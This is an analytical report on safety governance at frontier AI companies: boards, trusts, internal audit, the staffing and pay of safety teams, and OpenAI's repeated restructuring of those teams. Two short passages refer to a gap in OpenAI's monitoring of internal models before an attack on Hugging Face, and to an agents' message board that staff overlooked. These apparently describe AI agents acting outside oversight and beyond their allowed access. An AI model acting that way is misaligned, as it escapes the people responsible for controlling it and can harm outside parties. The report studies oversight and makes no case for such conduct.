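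Google's current framework doesn't specify whether this council or some other body would be told that a model had reached a critical level. Google may well have a working process for this, since it presents the framework as an addition to its existing safety practices, but outsiders can't hold the company to a process they can't see.

### Anthropic's trust and its scaling officer

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trust holds a special class of stock with no economic rights. This stock generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board's directors.

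The trust's stock carries no vote on other matters that go to stockholders generally. On those matters, a company that the seven co-founders own together will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes. That share will also give them control over the election of the remaining directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director, and Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs the board. The trustees can therefore choose most of the board that supervises the founders, who still run the company.

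Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The rule for OpenAI's directors is stricter, because they must not consider stockholders' interests at all in safety decisions. But Anthropic's trustees are further from the business than OpenAI's directors, most of whom serve on both boards.

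Replacing directors is a slow way to respond to a warning that arrives a week before launch. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Stelling and colleagues scored, the trust received the reports behind a deployment decision before the company went ahead. This gave the trustees a chance to object, but receiving the reports did not in itself allow them to stop a release.

The response to urgent problems depends heavily on the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff could report suspected breaches of the 2025 policy to the officer anonymously. Anthropic also promised to protect them from retaliation and to create a way for complaints about the officer to reach the board. But the officer both takes part in the decisions and oversees compliance with the policy, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell which was the main role.

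### The three lines model and internal audit

Banks separate these jobs using a well-established system called the three lines model. The first line is the people who run the business and take its risks, such as lenders. The second line helps the first manage those risks, and also monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the checking works and reports to the board instead of to senior executives.

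At an AI company, the people who build and release models would form the first line, and the capability testers would form the second. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer reports the level of risk to the board, and the head of audit advises it on how far to trust the chief risk officer. For example, if the testers told the board that a model could not help anyone make a weapon, internal auditors would ask how the model had been tested and whether anyone had pressed the testers to soften the result.

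The roles of building and checking are easy to confuse. Safeguards staff may think of themselves as checkers, but they are the wrong people to certify that a filter they built works. Schuett makes a similar point about evaluations during training, which the model's developers often run themselves.

Schuett also argued that an internal audit team could find weaknesses in risk management, give the board better information and provide a safe contact for whistleblowers. Research in other industries has linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. He warned that audits slow work down, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that auditors only find problems they have the skill to recognise. The last problem seems especially serious in AI, where there is still little agreement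 on what makes a good evaluation.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things auditors could examine: the model, the systems around it (such as access controls, logging and incident response), or the governance, meaning who may approve a release and who can override whom. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings last longer, but a company can have good procedures and still fail. The paper gives the example of Equifax, which had documented policies for handling risks and incidents before its 2017 data breach but left known security flaws unpatched.

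The paper favours having a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The internal auditors can keep the most sensitive material to themselves, while the outsiders add expertise and credibility. The paper's baseline is a yearly audit of high-risk areas, with more frequent checks where things change fast. After an unexpected incident, auditors could complete a rapid review in six to eight weeks. That is quick for an audit, but it is roughly 40 to 50% of the time between major model releases, which the paper puts at about 110 days.

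The auditors' access to information matters at least as much as their independence. They can confirm from policy documents that a rule exists, but they need interviews, incident records and technical logs to find out whether staff follow it. In the summer of 2026, an auditor would have learned from OpenAI's public statements that the company considered monitoring its internal models important, but would have needed technical or operational records to find the gap in that monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face.

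The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already goes part of the way towards this. It asks signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that their risk management is adequate. Signatories can choose who does this, so a company can sign the code without setting up an audit team.

### How the frameworks score on governance

Stelling and colleagues' governance score covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. On each criterion, a company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the matter, 50% for decent information with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary commitment. The overall score is a weighted average. The median for the twelve companies was 20%. These are some of the results for the six developers above, in percent:

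| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | xAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance overall | 49 | 35 | 25 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| Executive risk officer | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Board risk committee | 25 | 90 | 10 or less | 10 or less | 10 or less | 10 or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Internal audit | 25 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
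| External audit | 75 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced, but the table still shows that no company is strong in every area. OpenAI has a board committee but no risk officer, while the reverse is true of Anthropic. Microsoft has the highest score for internal audit, with only half the available points.

A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may still have to invent good methods for measuring AI's risks, while good governance mostly requires them to adopt what banks, airlines and nuclear operators already do. This seems right, and it makes the low governance scores harder to excuse. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article, includes a proposal for a mandatory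 board committee on security and safety at AI startups.

The scores should not carry too much weight, though. OpenAI earned 90% for a board committee that, as far as outsiders can tell, has no staff of its own. The Emirati company G42 came second overall on governance, with 38%, and was the only company with a full management committee for risk. SaferAI, which did the scoring, had contributed to G42's framework. SaferAI discloses this, but its involvement may have helped G42 write what the scorers were looking for.

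### Independence or closeness

The case for independence is mostly about incentives. A pause can cost a developer a lot of money, so the people involved have strong reasons to conclude that their safeguards are good enough, as Schuett notes. Even an honest person who has spent a year on a model will tend to find innocent explanations for a bad result. A tester whose manager has no stake in the launch is under less pressure to do so.

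Defenders of embedded work can reply that making a team separate doesn't give it knowledge or power. A separate team sees only what others choose to pass on, and a chief executive who dislikes its findings can cut off its access or close it. A separate team can even make matters worse if engineers start to see safety as another department's problem.

Working close to the engineers also has advantages. The first signs of trouble often appear in training runs and logs, where engineers are likely to see them before anyone else, and flaws are usually easier to fix early. Gomez and colleagues similarly argue that in-house auditors can learn how safety processes work in practice and check whether anyone fixed the problems they found.

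But people who work close to a system also get used to what they see every day. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in May but didn't recognise its importance, and the evaluations were still going in July. Insiders also have trouble convincing outsiders, who may see them as assessing their own work. Gomez and colleagues want a cooling-off period before technical or safety staff who become auditors can audit controls they recently helped to design.

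Separating the jobs would resolve much of this disagreement. The people who build safeguards and watch for odd behaviour should work close to the engineers. The people who decide whether the evidence is good enough for a release should not report to anyone who needs the release to happen. This costs more, and a small company may not have enough specialists to fill both roles. It also works only if executives can't easily get rid of the independent reviewers. Internal auditors in banks have some protection because they report to the board. Under the published procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic, test results go to executives before they reach the board.

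## Who works in the teams and how they are recruited

Long-term risk teams need people who can build and study AI models, and people who understand weapons, cyberattacks or the law. Few applicants have both kinds of expertise, so companies recruit the two groups separately and pay them quite differently.

### The occupations

Machine-learning researchers design the alignment and interpretability experiments, and engineers build the software that runs them. Job titles often don't distinguish the two roles. At Anthropic, every technical employee, from new hire to founder, is a "Member of Technical Staff", according to *Mission as Management*, a blog post that draws on Time magazine's profile of the company. The title doesn't show whether someone works on safety.

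Subject specialists are easier to spot because their job titles name the harm they work on. In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to stop users from misusing its models for purposes ranging from nuclear weapons to financial scams. One advertisement, Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026), offered $245,000 to $285,000 a year for enforcing the company's usage policy. Applicants needed a nuclear-related degree or experience, as well as a background in trust and safety, and Anthropic warned them about disturbing material and on-call duties.

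The analyst for chemicals and explosives reads real exchanges between users and the model. According to *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms*, the analyst must decide quickly whether a user is doing harmless research or making a credible attempt at harm. A question about how pesticides attack the nervous system could come from a toxicology student or a poisoner, so the analyst presumably has to look at what else the user asked. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reports that the work involves no coding and that Anthropic wants people who can think like an attacker.

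Anthropic has also hired technical staff for the same subjects. Another of its advertisements, *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, was for a job on a team that develops safety systems and policy limits for weapons, cyberattacks and other dangerous technologies. A suspicious request about enriching uranium might trigger a filter that this engineer built and then go to the nuclear analyst for a decision.

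Other safeguards jobs are closer to evaluation or to everyday trust and safety. Anthropic's *Enforcement Operations Lead* is for someone to run and monitor tests of models before and after launch, and Anthropic describes the role as an analyst position despite its title. On 10 July 2026, Anthropic published listings for *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety*. Only the cyber harm job has much to do with catastrophic risk.

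Forecasters estimate when AI will reach a given ability and how fast it will improve afterwards. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, led a team that did this kind of work at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that an early summary of the team's hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." To study "soon", he estimated how much computation a human brain performs, which gives a rough idea of how much an equally capable machine might need. His colleague Tom Davidson modelled how AI could speed up economic growth.

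Policy analysts help write the rules that enforcement staff apply, and some do governance research. Lawyers work out what laws such as California's require of the company.

### Routes into the teams

Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how their money and careers can help others most, is an important source of recruits. Many of its members came to see AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks. The movement's *Opportunities Board* advertised Anthropic's nuclear analyst job, which it classed as a direct way to work on an important cause, alongside jobs at OpenAI and Apollo Research. The board also lists fellowships, which typically give newcomers a stipend and a mentor for a few months of research. They suit people with a relevant degree but no experience of working on AI safety.

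Some people come to these teams from universities by way of philanthropy or nonprofits. Carlsmith was a graduate student in philosophy before he joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019. Two of his colleagues there moved to nonprofits in 2025, Davidson to Forethought and Lukas Finnveden to Redwood Research. People also leave companies for outside organisations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

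Senior staff often come from rivals. Jan Leike had already moved from DeepMind to OpenAI when he resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic later that month. He said his new team would work on three subjects:

- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems whose work they can't fully check;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, or whether a strong model can learn good behaviour from a weaker supervisor;
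- automated alignment research, in which AI systems do some of the research themselves.

In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) thought one recruit's new job sounded almost identical to his old one. She suggested that a company's safety record was becoming a recruiting advantage, at a time when experienced AI researchers and engineers could reportedly earn as much as $10 million.

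Dylan Scandinaro moved in the opposite direction, from an AI safety team at Anthropic to OpenAI. In December 2025, Sam Altman warned that the job of running OpenAI's catastrophic-risk assessments would be stressful (Rogelberg, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, 2025). In February 2026, Altman announced that Scandinaro had taken it (Tang, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*). The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Scandinaro as warning of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm." About five months later, he moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

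Leike's move fits Lazzaro's explanation better than Scandinaro's move does. But someone who cares about safety can reasonably join the company with the worse reputation, because an extra safety researcher may make more difference there. Pay and the chance to run a team may also matter, and outsiders usually have to guess how much each reason mattered. Carlsmith, unusually, has published his reasons at length.

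### Carlsmith's case for joining, and the replies

In November 2025 Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants its model to have. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, and that a wiser world would bar every company, including Anthropic, from developing superintelligence with current knowledge. But he also thought the job might be the best way for him to help.

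Carlsmith first argued that the job itself was valuable, because a badly written constitution could permit great harm even if the model obeyed it perfectly. He granted that it may be easy to write an instruction forbidding an AI to take over the world and hard to get the AI to obey any instructions at all, in which case better instructions won't help much. He gave this objection some weight but thought the work worth trying. In the comments on his Effective Altruism Forum post, a reader called calebp was less excited than others about shaping AI personalities, but allowed that it might turn out to be very important.

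Carlsmith also judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. As a frontier developer, it can study the most capable models directly, publish evidence of danger and set an example for the industry, and he thought these benefits outweighed its contribution to the race between companies. Adler was far more critical a year later, telling Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

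Carlsmith supported his judgement by imagining the industry without Anthropic, which seemed worse to him. He acknowledged that the comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of counting on Anthropic to do good when doing so would cripple its business. That caveat weakens his case considerably, because some of the most valuable things on his list, such as campaigning for a pause, are also among the most damaging to the company's business.

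However, Carlsmith's decision didn't depend on Anthropic being good for the world overall. He conceded that a new employee tends to strengthen whatever the company is already doing, but said one person's work can still push in a better direction. Greg Colbourn, a critic on the forum, replied that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the company. He thought Carlsmith could do a lot as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty on advanced AI.

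The crux seems to be how the job compares with the alternative. A job can do some good and still be much worse than the alternative, so Carlsmith's argument is incomplete without that comparison. He said much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that. Colbourn named an alternative but did not show that it was likely to succeed.

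Some people in the field think safety work should concentrate on ways to slow or halt frontier development, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint, and that companies will resist it. Carlsmith supports restraint, but argued that a pause would mainly give people time to learn how to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that research as well. He added that companies can strengthen the case for restraint by sharing evidence of danger. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that many Anthropic employees seemed to share Carlsmith's fears, but those fears did not seem to guide the company's lobbying.

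Another worry was that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. Staff who think alike may all miss the same problem, and other organisations lose people they need. Carlsmith accepted that he was making this worse. Calebp was glad about Carlsmith's move, but thought that many others who could join Anthropic could do something more ambitious for the world.

Carlsmith negotiated in advance what he could say publicly. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A LessWrong reader asked why, then, he had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it was safe. Carlsmith answered that he was still thinking about the public support condition and might yet sign. Several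 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, so working at these companies doesn't rule out signing, but it is hard to know how many others wanted to sign and kept quiet.

He also feared that life inside the company would change his views. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic, and it helped that he had published his main opinions before joining. Colbourn pointed to an automated critique, which said the post underexplored how rationalisation might lead many safety researchers to make similar excuses for joining companies they think dangerous. Carlsmith promised to treat any serious restriction on his writing as a strong reason to leave. This is a better safeguard than more careful reasoning, because others can at least see whether he keeps publishing. Clever people can reason carefully and still rationalise.

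Finally, Carlsmith's arrival might make people trust Anthropic more than they should. He tried to prevent this by listing his disagreements with the company and its record. He thought, for example, that changes to its safety framework showed the limits of voluntary policies. Colbourn said Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not taking the job. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that Carlsmith had merely weighed the same objections differently.

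Michael Dickens, another reader, asked what would have to happen for Anthropic to drop out of the race, a step Carlsmith thought might one day be right. A LessWrong commenter quoted Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, answering a related question. Speaking for himself, Karnofsky said he would want to stop if a model could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of malice. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade other companies or governments to act, which leaves a lot to the judgement of people who own shares in the company.

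### Pay, shares and the freedom to speak

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity (shares or options to buy them), which vests, or becomes fully the employee's, over time. A commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year, roughly twice the advertised salary of the nuclear analyst. OpenAI offered its head of preparedness up to $555,000 before any equity.

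A reader named Adam argued that someone in Carlsmith's position should refuse equity as a basic precaution. A safety evaluator who finds a model too dangerous to release may reduce the value of their own shares. An Anthropic employee replied that equity hardly affected their decisions, and that colleagues' opinions and the wish to keep a prestigious job were much stronger sources of bias. Another commenter answered that people often don't notice what influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had reason to doubt the claim.

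Carlsmith decided to keep his equity for now, and to give it up later if his role or the situation changed. He said openly that he wanted the money partly for donations and partly for himself and his family. He also considered general rules for safety staff. Paying them the same total in cash would remove this conflict of interest, but asking them to give up equity without replacing it would mean a very large pay cut. Some strong researchers who care about both safety and money would then work on making models more capable instead.

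Giving the shares away doesn't fully solve the problem either. According to the Anthropic employee, the company matches donations three to one on up to half the equity of relatively early staff, and one to one on up to a quarter for later staff. An early employee who gives $1 million of shares could therefore direct $4 million to charity. If the share price halves before the donation, the charities receive $2 million less, so even an employee who wants none of the money has a reason to care about the price.

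Equity also affects how people hear a warning. One commenter thought an employee who owns shares might persuade colleagues more easily, because they would all lose money together. Outside the company, the same employee may seem to be promoting it, since many people believe that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, after four months there. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that employees had to stay for six months before any equity vested, so he could say that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

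Contracts can restrict speech more directly. OpenAI once made employees sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company. Anthropic used secret non-disparagement agreements, but Carlsmith said it had stopped using them and no longer enforced the old ones.

### Anthropic's culture after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day. By 28 November, when Nolan's article appeared, its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. On those figures, an employee with $1.76 million of shares lost around $700,000 in nine days. Staff can now see how the share price changes after a delayed model or a public warning, which was much harder when the company was private. But those who can sell their shares may find it easier to leave or to risk annoying their managers.

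Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. The company has since grown to more than 5,000 people, up from the 2,500 that Fortune reported when Anthropic confidentially filed for the listing. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. In August, Fortune (2026) reported a worry inside the company that money might come before the mission.

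Anthropic tries to select for commitment. *Mission as Management* cites an interview question about whether the applicant would accept losing the value of their stock if the company withheld models it couldn't guarantee were safe. The question is sensible, but a determined applicant can easily learn the right answer. According to Fortune, some candidates were reportedly spending more than $4,000 on private coaching for the hiring process.

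Dario Amodei has said that he spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture. He told an interviewer that he can be "unfiltered" with employees because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts (Fortune, 2026). Candour from leaders may well help staff raise concerns, but it would help less if managers came to trust mainly people who already agreed with them.

Anthropic denies that commercial success has displaced its purpose. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that developers can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety. At the listing, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz called the company's safety culture relatively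 strong but still inadequate.

The company's links with effective altruism are also disputed. Anthropic has said that Dario and Daniela Amodei never formally identified as effective altruists, according to *The 2tn moral machine*, a newsletter article. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects that the listing has given great wealth to employees who belong to the movement or sympathise with it. Some of that money will probably go to safety nonprofits, including organisations that assess Anthropic or compete with it for staff. But shared origins have not made the safety community loyal to the company. More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and Adler told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

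## How the teams are created, merged and dissolved

OpenAI has had four named teams for long-term or catastrophic risk since mid-2023. It closed three of them, and it disputes a report that it closed the fourth, Preparedness, in the summer of 2026. Outsiders can follow this history in more detail than any other frontier developer's, partly because many former OpenAI employees have talked to journalists.

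| Team | Purpose | Leaders | Period | Where people and duties went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Make AI much smarter than people follow human intent | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | Some staff moved to other teams, and several left |
| AGI Readiness | Prepare the company and society for AGI | Miles Brundage | Closed in October 2024 | Economists went to the chief economist, other staff to various teams, and some projects to Mission Alignment |
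| Mission Alignment (seven people) | Promote the company's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to early 2026 | All seven moved to other roles |
| Preparedness | Assess and reduce catastrophic risks from frontier models | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | From late 2023; OpenAI says it still exists | Senior researchers each took one subject, such as cybersecurity |

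### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI reorganised its safety work in 2023 after Dave Willner, its head of trust and safety, stepped down in July. Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) relays a report that the company stopped looking for a successor and replaced his division with three teams: Superalignment, Preparedness and Safety Systems, the last of which would work on releasing models safely. Superalignment had existed since July, so OpenAI was partly reorganising around teams it already had.

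OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to solve its problem, but the team lasted ten months. The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication about AI companies, reports that Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, backed down under pressure and never returned to the office. He was therefore away for more than half of the team's existence. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

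When Leike publicly explained his resignation, he complained that OpenAI had come to treat safety as less important than "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He did not single out any one release.

Fortune then reported that Superalignment never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it. The shortfall would have hurt this team more than most, because it planned to run automated alignment researchers on a large scale.

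The pledge also covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it had later. If OpenAI's total tripled over the following year, the promised amount would be only about 7% of the new total. The announcement set no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could in principle have provided most of the computing power near the end of the four years. After OpenAI closed the team, outsiders had no obvious way to check whether alignment research ever got the rest of what was promised.

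John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work after Leike, left for Anthropic in August 2024. Some of the remaining Superalignment staff moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

### The departures of 2024

That month, a claim began to circulate that about half of OpenAI's roughly 30 safety staff had left. Its only source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. That is a loss of about 14 people, or 47%, which Fortune's headline gave as "nearly half".

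Kokotajlo had left the company four months before Fortune published this estimate. Goldman named ten of the people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, and Kokotajlo makes eleven. These names give the estimate decent support, but it still depends on his memory and his view of whose work counted as AGI safety.

With numbers this small, minor errors change the percentage a lot. If the number of people working on AGI safety fell from 28 to 18, 36% had left, but if it fell from 32 to 14, 56% had. The figure could also change when people repeated it. Two months later, The Obsolete Newsletter cited Fortune as reporting that "more than half" had gone.

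Kokotajlo also tracked a fixed group of people, so his count could only fall. It left out anyone OpenAI hired for safety work or moved into it during 2024. His estimate is therefore better evidence of how much experience the company lost than of how many people still worked on safety.

Some of the losses would have happened anyway. The newsletter's author looked up four papers from 2019 and 2020 that Brundage co-wrote, and found that only five of the 29 OpenAI authors were still at the company. He admitted that this meant little by itself, since five years is a very long time at a startup. Without the departure rate for OpenAI's other researchers, it is hard to tell whether safety staff were leaving unusually fast.

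Kokotajlo couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but he attributed the departures to people "individually giving up" as OpenAI moved towards products. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about risk. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

A commentary in Lawfare treated the departures from OpenAI as a warning sign, but overstated what they show. It argued that because OpenAI had the best models to study and great resources, people who truly feared AI would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned safety work. But people also leave when another job looks better, and Leike was doing much the same research at Anthropic before the end of the month. Still, when several people leave for a rival to do similar work, they presumably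 expect better conditions there.

Departing staff may leave serious complaints out of their farewell messages. OpenAI used to require them to sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, a practice that became public because Kokotajlo refused to sign. The Obsolete Newsletter suggests another reason, which is that a public complaint puts pressure on the company but may also discourage other safety-minded people from joining. Someone who thinks OpenAI can still improve may therefore choose to leave politely.

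### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The newsletter was referring to Miles Brundage, who resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI. In the same announcement, he mentioned that the company was disbanding his AGI Readiness team. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. By "ready" he meant roughly that a company could develop, release and govern increasingly capable AI safely and for people's benefit. He treated whether OpenAI would be ready in time as a separate question.

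Brundage gave several reasons for leaving. OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, although he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write the company's policies. He expected to have more influence as an independent researcher. He had already told executives and the board a good deal about what he thought OpenAI needed to do. One reader took this last remark as a sign that they had not been listening, which is possible, but Brundage didn't say so.

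In his message to colleagues, Brundage described where everyone on the team would go, which is rare. The economic research group, until recently part of AGI Readiness, would move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The rest of the staff would go to other teams, and Brundage was working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment. One colleague who had worked closely with Brundage on governance left soon afterwards, citing Brundage's departure and the end of the team.

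A researcher's work can change under a new manager even if the subject stays the same. TechBriefly (2026) quotes the farewell message of an economist who later left OpenAI over a "growing tension between conducting rigorous analysis and serving as an informal promotional entity". This was one person's judgement, but a team whose job was to point out where OpenAI fell short would probably have better protected an economist whose results might embarrass the company.

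Altman announced Mission Alignment on 25 September 2024, the same day Mira Murati, the chief technical officer, and two important researchers said they were leaving. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In early 2026 OpenAI transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist".

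It is debatable whether the mission alignment team was a long-term risk team. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a team that worked to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". That sounds like alignment research, whereas promoting a mission could consist mostly of talking to colleagues. Gizmodo guessed that the team was the successor to Superalignment. Brundage's message links it more directly to AGI Readiness, since some of his team's projects moved to mission alignment. Any project that moved there needed another team about fifteen months later, when OpenAI disbanded mission alignment.

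### The merger of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its remaining safety teams under Mia Glaese, who was already vice president of research and head of alignment, according to a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, that WIRED saw. Glaese became vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her.

Jain replaced Johannes Heidecke, who left the company. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run Safety Systems since 2024, where his responsibilities included the tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

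In the memo, Chen linked the change to OpenAI's faster pace. The company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had much less time between releases, which kept increasing the demands on safety staff. This is a sensible reason to bring testers closer to the people who train the models, but it supports having independent testers just as strongly.

Other senior people left at about the same time. Achiam resigned a few days before the news about Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, also left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, followed in August after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* describes her as reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist. If so, her resignation left the company without one.

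### Preparedness before the dispute

OpenAI's Preparedness team had an unsettled history well before the summer of 2026. Its first head was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing the move. A former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

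Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the team day to day. According to Tech Digest, Lilian Weng, another safety leader, shared the oversight for a time. In spring 2025 Candela left the job for what he called an intern position on a team working on uses of AI in healthcare. OpenAI again made no announcement, and the news came out through his LinkedIn profile.

In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and that preparedness work was now spread across several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. This sounds much like the arrangement that drew so much attention sixteen months later, but in 2025 hardly anyone concluded that OpenAI had closed the preparedness team.

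OpenAI then advertised for a new head in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman described the job as reducing harms such as those to users' mental health and cybersecurity. The job had therefore come to include matters closer to trust and safety. Scandinaro started in February 2026 and held the post for about five months. None of the three heads lasted a year, and the post was apparently vacant for around ten months.

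### Whether OpenAI disbanded it

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's duties to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which relays more of the report, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". A source at the company said staff were anxious that it was not focused enough.

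On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told several publications, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. All reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety".

In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the claim that OpenAI had disbanded the team. It understood that Scandinaro no longer led the team but that nothing else had changed. The Next Web also printed the denial and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

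In both accounts, the work continued, senior researchers had divided it by subject, and Scandinaro had moved on. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether the senior researchers still belonged to one team called Preparedness or had each become part of another team.

Who the staff report to matters more than what the team is called. The Next Web originally wrote that no single team had an overall view any more, and that people inside the teams shipping the product now made the judgements about critical risks. If every subject leader reports to Jain, the second claim is probably wrong, and Jain can combine their findings. But she also runs the rest of safety systems, whereas a head of Preparedness could work on catastrophic risk full time.

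The restructuring Brockman described is also hard to reconcile with Engadget's report of a single change of leader. Perhaps Brockman meant the wider merger of safety with research, and the Financial Times's sources experienced that merger as the end of their team. Even people inside OpenAI may not have known exactly what the team included. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that information about safety procedures was so divided up that they "could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it.

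On this evidence, OpenAI removed the team's separate head but kept at least part of its function. A published list of current Preparedness staff, or the appointment of a new head, would do more to settle the question than another statement. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 refers to a Head of Preparedness, so a long vacancy in that post would count against the denial. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, after the team had supposedly gone, which is some evidence that the function survived, though the company did not say who made that decision.

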